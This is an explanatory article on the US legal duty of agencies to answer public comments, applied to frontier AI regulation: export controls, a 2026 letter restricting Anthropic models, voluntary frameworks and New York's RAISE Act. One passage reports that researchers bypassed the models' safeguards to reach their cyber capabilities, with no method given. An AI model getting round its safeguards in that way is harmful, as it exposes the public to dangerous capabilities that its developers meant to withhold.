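# The duty to respond to public evidence in frontier AI rulemaking

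## What the duty to respond is and where it comes from

In United States administrative law, the duty to respond is a government agency's obligation to answer significant public comments on a rule it has proposed. The duty matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to place requirements on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, while the evidence about those models changes from month to month. A regulator may propose a safety test in the spring and by summer receive experimental results suggesting that the test measures the wrong thing, which raises the question of whether it must respond to them.

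Federal law usually requires a regulator to respond to experimental evidence that bears closely enough on a binding rule. The regulator does not have to agree with the evidence, but it must either change the rule or explain publicly why the evidence did not persuade it. A court can block a rule if the regulator ignored a serious objection. Judges developed this duty over almost fifty years, and Congress never wrote it into the general statute on rulemaking.

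### Agencies, rules and an invented example

An agency is a body, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency, to which Congress has given power over some field. Congress passes broad statutes, and agencies turn them into specific rules (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). A rule, or regulation, in this sense is a binding requirement that an agency issues to carry out a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies work, defines "rule" more broadly to include statements of how an agency reads the law, which do not bind the public as a statute would.

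Suppose Congress had given an agency power over the release of AI models, and the agency proposed that developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) before releasing it. The test would measure how much the model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. This rule assumes that the amount of computing used in training identifies the dangerous models, and that the test detects dangerous help. Outsiders can check both claims. Suppose too that a university laboratory sends the agency results from a model that was trained with a tenth of that computing and gives just as much help on the same biological tasks. If the laboratory is right, the threshold is too high to cover some of the models the rule is meant to catch.

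### Notice and comment, step by step

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out the usual rulemaking procedure, called notice and comment. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the proposal and either give its terms or describe the issues involved. Since 2023 it must also include a link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the supporting documents and the comments as they arrive. Most federal agencies keep their dockets on Regulations.gov.

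During the comment period that follows, the agency must let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", and it can decide whether to hear them in person as well. Section 553 sets no minimum length for this period. It also requires no credentials, so the laboratory, a frontier developer and a retired schoolteacher could all comment on the example rule. Kochan (2018) notes in *The Commenting Power*, a guide for would-be commenters, that a comment may support the proposal, oppose it or suggest improvements.

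When the comment period closes, officials consider the comments and decide whether to drop the proposal, issue it as it stands or revise it. Kochan notes that the final version should be the proposed rule or a logical outgrowth of it. An agency that goes ahead publishes the rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. This statement is usually part of the preamble, the explanation that precedes the rule's legal text. The agency answers comments in the preamble.

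A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. From then on it has the force of law, and a new administration must generally go through notice and comment again to repeal it. Any interested person may also petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule.

### How "consider" came to mean "respond"

The word "respond" does not appear in section 553. The key phrase in section 553(c) is "consideration of the relevant matter presented", and a duty to consider comments does not logically entail a duty to reply to them, as the administrative law scholar Levin (2025) acknowledges in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. The invented agency could read the laboratory's results carefully, reject them for excellent reasons, keep those reasons to itself and still comply with the text.

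Judges grew dissatisfied with that reading once agencies began to make major policy through rules in the 1960s and 1970s. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules, gave an early statement of the duty in *Automotive Parts & Accessories Association, Inc. v. Boyd* (1968). A maker of car accessories and two trade associations had challenged a federal safety standard that required factory-fitted head restraints on the front seats of all new passenger cars from January 1, 1969. The judges wrote that if court review was to be meaningful, the agency's statement of basis and purpose had to let them see which major policy issues had come up and why the agency had reacted to them as it did. In this early form, the duty served the courts, which needed to see an agency's reasoning in order to review it.

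The D.C. Circuit limited the duty to respond in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a decision better known for requiring agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposal. The court held that a comment must be material before an agency's failure to respond to it becomes a concern.

A case about smoked whitefish four years later illustrates the duty better than any other from the period. After several cases of botulism in 1960 and 1963, the FDA proposed in 1969 that processors heat all hot-smoked fish to 180 degrees Fahrenheit for at least 30 minutes, at a salt level of 3.5%. The processor Nova Scotia Food Products commented that this heat would completely destroy certain types of fish as a product. Its trade association wrote that the requirement was neither commercially feasible nor based on sound evidence about the fish. The government's own Bureau of Commercial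 Fisheries suggested that nitrite and salt could make lower temperatures safe, an approach the FDA had already accepted for chub.

The FDA adopted an industry suggestion to allow 150 degrees for fish with 5% salt. But it never answered the point about nitrite, and it never stated that anyone could produce a saleable whitefish under its requirements. In its final explanation, it said that these were the safest requirements then known and that it should establish them without further delay.

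The company did not comply, and in 1976 the government took it to court. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that the FDA had the legal power to regulate the hazard. But it held the rule invalid as applied to the company, partly because the FDA had not disclosed scientific material it relied on and partly because it had not answered important comments. The court wrote that agencies do not have "quite the prerogative of obscurantism reserved to legislatures", meaning that an agency, unlike Congress, must explain its rules.

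Nobody in the whitefish case doubted that botulism kills, and the FDA may have been right about the temperature. An agency defending the example frontier AI rule could likewise be right that the largest models are dangerous and still lose, because it had written nothing about the laboratory's smaller model.

The Supreme Court stated the duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015), where Justice Sotomayor wrote that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". She cited two earlier court decisions for this, but no text from the Act. The sentence is dictum, meaning that the outcome did not depend on it. It appears in a summary of the ordinary procedure, in a case about whether the Department of Labor could change its interpretation of an overtime regulation, as applied to mortgage-loan officers, without inviting comments. The Court held that it could, because section 553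 exempts interpretive rules from that requirement. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justices Scalia and Thomas concurred only in the judgment and so did not join the opinion containing the sentence. Levin reports that appeals courts have since relied on it without apparent reluctance.

### The problem of *Vermont Yankee*

The sentence is in tension with an older decision that the justices invoked in the same opinion. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), the Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of the uranium fuel cycle when licensing reactors. The Council, an environmental group, complained that the Commission had not allowed discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence) or cross-examination. The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule, even though the Commission had done more than section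 553 required. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Rehnquist wrote that section 553 generally sets "the maximum procedural requirements" that Congress was willing to let courts impose on rulemaking, though agencies may choose to add more.

On its face, *Vermont Yankee* forbids the duty to respond, a procedure that judges demand and section 553 does not mention. In *Perez*, the Court endorsed that duty, then a few pages later used *Vermont Yankee* to strike down another judge-made procedure. Levin finds the Court's indifference to the conflict striking.

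Lawyers have two ways around the difficulty. They can read "consideration" generously and treat a written answer as the proof that it took place, so that courts are enforcing a step Congress prescribed. Or they can look at the quality of the decision instead of the procedure. In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court sent the fuel-cycle rule back so that the lower court could decide whether the record justified it. A rule may fail that test if the agency had no reply to a serious objection, even if it followed every required step. Courts relied mainly on this second argument for decades. Since *Perez*, the duty has also been a procedural step in its own right, which agencies expect to take even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

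Levin attributes the duty's survival more to habit and consensus than to logic. Courts have seldom read the 1946 Act word for word, and by 2015 agency lawyers had long answered comments as a matter of routine. Congress had written the duty into narrower statutes, including the Regulatory Flexibility Act, and the American Bar Association had favoured adding it to section 553 since 1981. Levin sees one possible sceptic on the present Court, Justice Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge argued on *Vermont Yankee* grounds against the disclosure doctrine from *Portland Cement*. But Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have since relied on the *Perez* sentence without reservation, in a dissent in *Biden v. Missouri*. Even if the Court rejected the procedural version, the older version would probably remain, because it rests on a different section of the Act.

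### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

That other section is section 706, which tells judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In practice the test requires much more than avoiding whim. Its leading statement comes from a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. By the Justice Department's account, few drivers wore seat belts, so the Secretary of Transportation turned to passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people without their having to do anything. A 1977 amendment required carmakers to phase them in, beginning with 1982 models. A later administration cancelled the requirement. The justices held that it had not adequately explained the decision, in part because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

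Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to use, or entirely failed to consider an important part of the problem. It also fails if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence before it, or if the result is too implausible to be explained by expert judgment. An unanswered comment can be good evidence of several of these faults at once.

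In a challenge to the example rule, a court would examine how the agency responded to the laboratory's results. It would not decide whether 10^26 operations is the best threshold, because judges are not supposed to ask whether they would have written the same rule. The agency might have replied that the smaller model performed well because of specialised biology data, which few developers use, or that a lower threshold would require testing hundreds of harmless models. Either reply could be enough if the record supported it. Ignoring the results would put the whole rule at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a pollution plan over an objection that the Environmental Protection Agency had not reasonably answered.

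### The reasons for the duty, and the charges against it

The simplest reason to make officials answer in writing is that they make fewer mistakes when they do. In *The Right to Be Taken Seriously* (2012), which Levin draws on, Jonathan Weinberg observed that decision-makers routinely start with incomplete information, unexamined biases and a limited sense of what is possible. Daniel Deacon argued in *Responding to Alternatives* (2024) that having to give reasons also pushes them to think through other courses of action. The argument is especially strong for frontier AI, where agencies need outsiders to tell them what they have missed. Tran and colleagues note that AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence of their impacts, and that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce the expertise regulators rely on.

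The duty also directs that effort fairly efficiently, because commenters pick the issues. If nobody questions the biological test in the example rule and everyone questions the threshold, the agency can spend its effort on the threshold. By contrast, the Regulatory Accountability Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2011 but which never became law, would have made agencies address a fixed checklist of considerations in every rulemaking, whether or not anyone cared about them.

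Written reasons also give judges something to review, and Deacon adds that they let the public hold an agency to account. The remaining argument, from legitimacy, is that people whom a rule disadvantages are owed an explanation. Jerry Mashaw described reason-giving as treating them as entitled to take part in "a dialogue about official policies". Weinberg accepted a modest version of this argument, that a fair hearing for citizens' arguments makes government more legitimate. But he denied that notice and comment puts citizens on an equal footing, because much of the consultation takes place out of public view and officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants. Levin narrows the claim further. In his account the agency owes its answers to the public at large, so a preamble may answer many similar comments together without naming the people who wrote them.

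Critics object that replying to comments delays rules and can lead agencies to abandon them, an effect administrative lawyers call ossification. They also argue that the duty helps regulated firms, because well-funded groups can gain control of an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of their comments. Wendy Wagner named this information capture in 2010.

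## Check whether a US federal AI measure carries the duty

Most federal actions on frontier AI since 2024 carry no duty to respond to comments. Commenters usually have a right to a response only if an agency issued the measure, it is a binding rule, and no exemption covers it. If courts cannot review the measure, the agency may still have a legal duty to respond, but commenters lose the usual way of enforcing it.

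The invented example rule would carry the duty because an agency would issue it under a statute, developers would have to run the biological test, and a developer could sue. Congress would not need to mention comments in that statute, because section 559 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a later statute displace the Act's procedures only if it does so expressly.

### Presidents, guidance and requests for information

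The Act applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. A President can therefore sign an executive order without inviting comments, and nobody can challenge the order itself under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. But if the President ordered an agency to adopt the example rule, the agency would still have to publish a proposal and respond to the laboratory whose smaller model did just as well on the biological tasks.

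An agency can also avoid the duty by advising instead of requiring. Section 553 exempts interpretive rules, like the one in *Perez*, and general statements of policy, in which an agency explains how it plans to use its powers. Voluntary technical standards fall outside the duty because a company can lawfully ignore them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST took comments on drafts, though section 553 did not require it to.

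Courts can treat a document as a binding rule even when the agency calls it guidance. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside a guidance document on monitoring air pollution because officials were treating it as mandatory. If the example agency recommended its biological test but blocked the release of every model whose developer had skipped it, a court could treat the recommendation as a rule issued without the required notice and comment.

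A request for information creates no duty to respond either, even when it looks like a rulemaking. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The agency collected comments through the same public website that agencies use for rulemaking. That July it published a report advising the government to monitor such models but not restrict them for now. It had proposed no rule, so a researcher who sent in contrary evidence had no legal claim to a reply.

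### Military matters, contracts and good cause

Even a binding rule is exempt from section 553 to the extent that it involves "a military or foreign affairs function". A War Department rule on how military units test AI models would probably qualify. The example rule would be less likely to qualify because it regulates American companies releasing commercial products, even though foreign governments might misuse the models it covers. Several courts have refused to apply the foreign-affairs exemption unless the agency shows that inviting comments would have undesirable international consequences. Otherwise the exemption could cover almost any rule with some effect abroad.

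Section 553 also exempts matters relating to government contracts, grants and benefits. The government could therefore write a safety test into its contracts with an AI developer without inviting public comment, although a separate procurement statute requires comment on many general purchasing rules.

The other main exemption is for urgency. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish the finding and its reasons with the rule. Agencies often use this exemption to issue an interim final rule and accept comments after it takes effect.

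Courts have accepted good cause where delay would plausibly cost lives. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed a rule requiring vaccination for staff at health facilities that receive federal money. The majority accepted the government's finding that issuing the rule before the winter flu season would reduce COVID-19 infections and deaths. Courts have been much less willing to accept convenience as good cause. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit cancelled an interim rule that let truck-engine makers pay penalties instead of meeting an emissions limit. The claimed emergency was one manufacturer's trouble in meeting a limit that its competitors had met.

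An agency would have a strong claim to good cause if it had evidence that someone was using a released model to build a biological weapon. Its claim would be weaker if it cited only the general pace of AI progress, and weaker still if it had also spent a year drafting the rule.

President Trump tried to extend the exemption to repeals in a memorandum of April 9, 2025. He directed agencies to repeal rules that were unlawful under ten listed Supreme Court decisions, without notice and comment where good cause allowed. The memorandum's theory is that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal. One of the ten decisions is *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court faulted the agency for not reasonably answering an objection.

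Older case law is hard to reconcile with the theory. The D.C. Circuit has limited "unnecessary" to routine changes of little consequence to industry and the public. In *Consumer Energy Council of America v. FERC* (1982), it also rejected an energy regulator's argument that it could revoke a gas-pricing rule without comments because the rule was legally defective. If an agency could skip the comment process by declaring its own rule unlawful, a new administration could remove the example rule without addressing the evidence that supported it.

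### The export-control exclusion

Export controls matter most for frontier AI, because the government has used them to restrict both chips and models. The Commerce Department runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4821 of title 50 (*Administrative procedure*, U.S. Code, 2024) exempts functions exercised under that statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions found elsewhere in title 50.

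The exclusion covers section 553, so Commerce can issue a binding export rule without proposing it or answering comments. It also covers sections 701 to 706, which let people sue over agency action and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so an exporter cannot use those sections to argue that Commerce ignored evidence. According to the National Academies Press, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already exempted Commerce's actions from judicial review under the Act, and was the only major export-control statute to do so.

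A court may still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress gave them. The Freedom of Information Act (section 552) also still applies because it is not on the list of excluded sections, so anyone may ask an agency for its records.

### The 2024 reporting proposal and the 2025 chip rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to issuing a frontier AI rule through notice and comment. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposal in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal would have required companies to notify the government every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a sufficiently large computing cluster. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, companies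 in the scheme with nothing to report would have had to confirm that. The bureau expected the information to help ensure that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and posed a limited risk of misuse.

The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial supplies for national defence. The Act exempts its regulations from section 553, but it requires at least 30 days for comments and written responses in the final regulation. Congress wrote into the Act the duty to respond that judges had to read into section 553.

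Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the use of computing thresholds. The invented laboratory's results concern the same weakness. The month-long comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and Commerce never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists that order as defunct. An agency must answer comments only if it issues a final rule, so Commerce never had to publish an answer to Omaar.

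Commerce used a shorter process in January 2025 for the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most capable closed models. The department issued it as an interim final rule under the export-control statute and invited comments until May 15, but on May 13 it announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department as saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and notes its claim that the rule would have burdened companies.

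Accounts differ on whether the chip rule was formally rescinded. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference would matter for most agencies because *State Farm*, the airbag case, requires them to justify rescinding a rule. But the export-control exclusion prevents anyone from using that decision to challenge Commerce for issuing or dropping the chip rule.

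### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, and under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights for anyone.

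On paper, the order fails the test because a President issued it and because the framework binds nobody. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and declined to publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

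An outside laboratory cannot usefully challenge a threshold it has never seen. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on behalf of the nonprofit Protect Democracy, explains that the group tried to obtain the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the group narrowed its request to the text, the framework's legal authority, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse.

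On October 30 the government refused to release any of its 30 AI framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated July 31, which officials withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged government communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

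### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the administration signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

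The letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full cyber capabilities. According to Just Security, Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. Outside researchers could have tested that claim, and their results might have shown whether restricting one company's models made anyone safer, but Commerce had no obligation to ask for them.

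Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere, and that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Section 4817 requires the government to include a notice-and-comment period when identifying such technologies. But a company that believed Commerce had skipped this step could not bring the usual claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. It would have to persuade a court that the letter exceeded Commerce's powers.

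Commerce also departed from its earlier position. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau had advised that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Under ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency that changes its position must acknowledge and explain the change. The export-control exclusion also removed that requirement.

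Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told members that the government had assessed the models' risks itself and that such letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications receive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should look at the Bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

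Speed is the better defence, because months of comments would have been a poor response if the safeguards really had failed. Even under section 553, Commerce could have claimed good cause to skip comments. An order addressed to one company is also usually not a rule under section 553, so it wouldn't need public comments anyway. But without the exclusion, a judge could still have asked for Commerce's evidence and reasons afterwards.

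The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, a claim that the exclusion does not block. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, it ended the controls altogether, which left little for a judge to cancel. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

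### Requests and voluntary commitments

Other companies received requests instead of orders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and it released the model more broadly after the administration approved the broader release in July.

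The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with AI companies on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. Nobody has to take public comments on those standards. If an agency later turned them into a rule under an ordinary regulatory statute, it would have to propose the rule and answer objections.

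| Measure | Issued by an agency? | Binding? | What takes it outside the duty | Does the agency have to answer comments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example rule (invented) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Open-weight consultation, February 2024 | Yes | No | It proposed no rule | No |
| AI reporting proposal, September 2024 | Yes | Only if finalised | Commerce never finalised it | Only in a final rule |
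| AI chip rule, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Export-control exclusion | No |
| Executive order and framework, June to August 2026 | The President issued the order; agencies designed the framework | No, on paper | Presidential order; voluntary framework | No |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Yes | Yes, on one company | Export-control exclusion; addressed to one company | No |
| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | White House offices | No | It was a request | No |
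| White House accord, September 2026 | President and companies | No | Voluntary commitments | No |

### Is the voluntary system really voluntary?

Critics argue that the government's requests now work as requirements. Adam Conner makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and returned to the subject in Lawfare with *The Many Open Questions* (2026). His main evidence is the sequence of events. Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited release at the government's request. Kessler's testimony supports him more directly. When asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

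The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Even so, a company deciding whether to decline the government's next request would have to take Kessler's answer seriously.

A challenger could invoke *Appalachian Power*, which allows a court to treat nominal guidance as a rule if officials enforce it as one. But the framework's text is secret, so it would be hard to prove what developers must do. And the threat behind the framework comes from export controls, where the Administrative Procedure Act gives no right to sue. The companies with the strongest grounds to complain also need the government's goodwill for their next release.

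Congress could settle by statute whether the duty applies. Conner wants any power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and counts the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the wider problem. If either bill gives an agency power to issue binding rules, section 553 will apply unless the bill provides otherwise. Some safety advocates would hesitate over that default. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour requiring government approval before dangerous models are released and think Congress must pass new legislation to allow this. But they warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for regulators trying to keep up with AI.

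The choice of statute could determine whether the duty applies, even if no one debates comments. Mayer Brown describes a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would amend the export-control statute to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, which could include using a frontier model over the internet. Unless Congress added a comment procedure, section 4821 would cover the new power too, and Commerce could set the terms of access to frontier models without responding to public evidence.

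## What US states and other governments must do with comments

The exclusion that frees federal export officials from answering comments does not apply to state governments. Each state has its own rulemaking statute, and some require a fuller written answer than section 553 does. New York matters most for frontier AI because its legislature has given an agency general power to make rules under a frontier AI law. The European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea also consult the public before regulating, but commenters there would find it harder to get a court to enforce a right to an answer.

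### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after she and lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment that gave the law its final form on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text published by the New York State Senate covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a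 single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Under the Act, each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how it assesses them. The Act does not require particular tests, so New York has not adopted anything like the example rule's compulsory biological test.

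An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance, will carry out the law. Section 1429 allows the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident.

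The office probably could not use this power to adopt the example rule. It could plausibly require developers to publish more about the biological tests they already run, but a compulsory test would add an obligation that the legislature left out. New York courts have stopped agencies from making that kind of choice. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy decision that belonged to the legislature.

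The invented laboratory would face a similar limit. The legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the Act, so the office cannot lower it by rule, and could say so if the laboratory raised the point in a comment on a reporting rule. The evidence would be more useful for the annual report that the office must send to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028, because that report can recommend changes to the law. The Act does not require the office to answer people who send it material for the report.

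Comments would have more force on questions that the Act leaves to the office. For example, the office may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of New York's, but only by regulation, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A researcher who found that the federal standard omitted a whole class of incidents would challenge the factual basis of the designation. The office must also revoke a designation that stops meeting the conditions.

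### Has the New York office proposed a rule?

Press coverage through mid-November 2026 described hiring and registration but no proposed rule. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on September 21 that the office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), had hired Marc Gilman as deputy director to oversee the rollout. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that DIGIT had opened a registration portal on November 10 and that large developers must register by January 1.

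The office is also unlikely to have its own rules, adopted through the ordinary process, when the law takes effect on January 1. A New York agency must normally publish a proposal at least 60 days before adopting it, so the office had to propose any such rules by early November.

The office can collect some information without making a rule. The Act lets it prescribe the form of the registration statement and the information developers must put in it, and New York's definition of a rule excludes forms and instructions that have no legal effect of their own. If the office used the registration form to demand, say, the full results of every biological test, a developer could argue that the form had become a rule and that the office had skipped public comment. *Appalachian Power* involved the same kind of argument about federal guidance.

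### What New York's procedure requires

New York's State Administrative Procedure Act governs most rulemaking in the state. Section 202, set out in the New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure* (2020), leaves much less to the agency and the courts than its federal counterpart, section 553. The agency publishes its proposal in the State Register and must normally accept comments for at least 60 days, whereas section 553 sets no minimum.

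New York's statute spells out most of the duties that federal judges had to derive from the word "consideration". When a New York agency adopts a rule, it must publish an "assessment of public comment". The assessment must summarise and analyse the issues commenters raised and the significant alternatives they suggested, give reasons for rejecting any of those alternatives, and describe the changes the agency made because of the comments. The agency must also address any significant difference between a commenter's estimate of the rule's cost and its own.

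The wording gives commenters a reason to propose something specific. Suppose New York's legislature did give DIGIT the power to adopt the example rule. If the laboratory wrote only that the threshold missed dangerous models, DIGIT would have to summarise and analyse the issue. If the laboratory also proposed triggering the test at 10^25 operations, and that counted as a significant alternative, DIGIT would have to explain why it rejected the proposal.

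An agency that substantially revises its proposal must publish the new text with an assessment of the earlier comments, then take comments for at least another 45 days. Commenters can therefore reply to the agency's answer before the rule is final, a chance that federal procedure usually does not give them. If DIGIT rejected the laboratory's results because the smaller model had been trained on unusual biology data, the laboratory could retrain the model without those data and submit the new results. The next assessment has to cover only comments that the agency has not already addressed.

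In New York, a proposal generally expires after 365 days unless the agency adopts it, though publishing a revised version in the last 90 days can add another 90. An agency that withdraws a proposal must give its reasons. Under these rules, the US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 reporting proposal would have expired unless the agency had withdrawn it and explained why. The deadline also puts pressure on a small office. The New York Department of Financial Services' assessment of comments on amendments to its cybersecurity rule, described in NYU's *Reading the Fine Print*, ran to 92 pages.

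New York also lets an agency adopt an emergency rule at once if that is necessary to protect public health, safety or general welfare and the usual notice would be contrary to the public interest. The agency must describe the danger and its expected duration, and explain why it cannot wait for the usual comment period. The rule generally lapses after 90 days unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure or readopts it, and each readoption lasts no more than 60 days. A federal interim final rule usually has no such time limit, so it can remain in force for years without the agency answering the comments on it. New York's procedure seems better for a fast-moving danger from a released model, because the agency can act immediately but must keep justifying the rule if it wants to avoid public comment.

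Researchers can also comment before an agency proposes a rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 202-D* describes the regulatory agendas that agencies publish in January to invite comments on rules they are considering. The duty to publish an assessment applies once the agency proposes the rule, so a researcher who wants a written answer should submit the evidence again then.

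Ballotpedia's *New York Administrative Procedure Act* notes that the Act lets courts review agencies' final decisions. Challengers usually bring an Article 78 proceeding, the state's standard lawsuit against an agency, and normally have four months to do so. They can argue that the agency did not substantially comply with section 202, or that the rule is arbitrary and capricious. An agency that loses on procedure can redo the rulemaking. After New York courts annulled a set of car-insurance regulations for procedural failures, the insurance superintendent repeated the process, and the state's highest court upheld the new version in *Medical Society v. Serio* (2003).

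### The proposed expansion of New York's law

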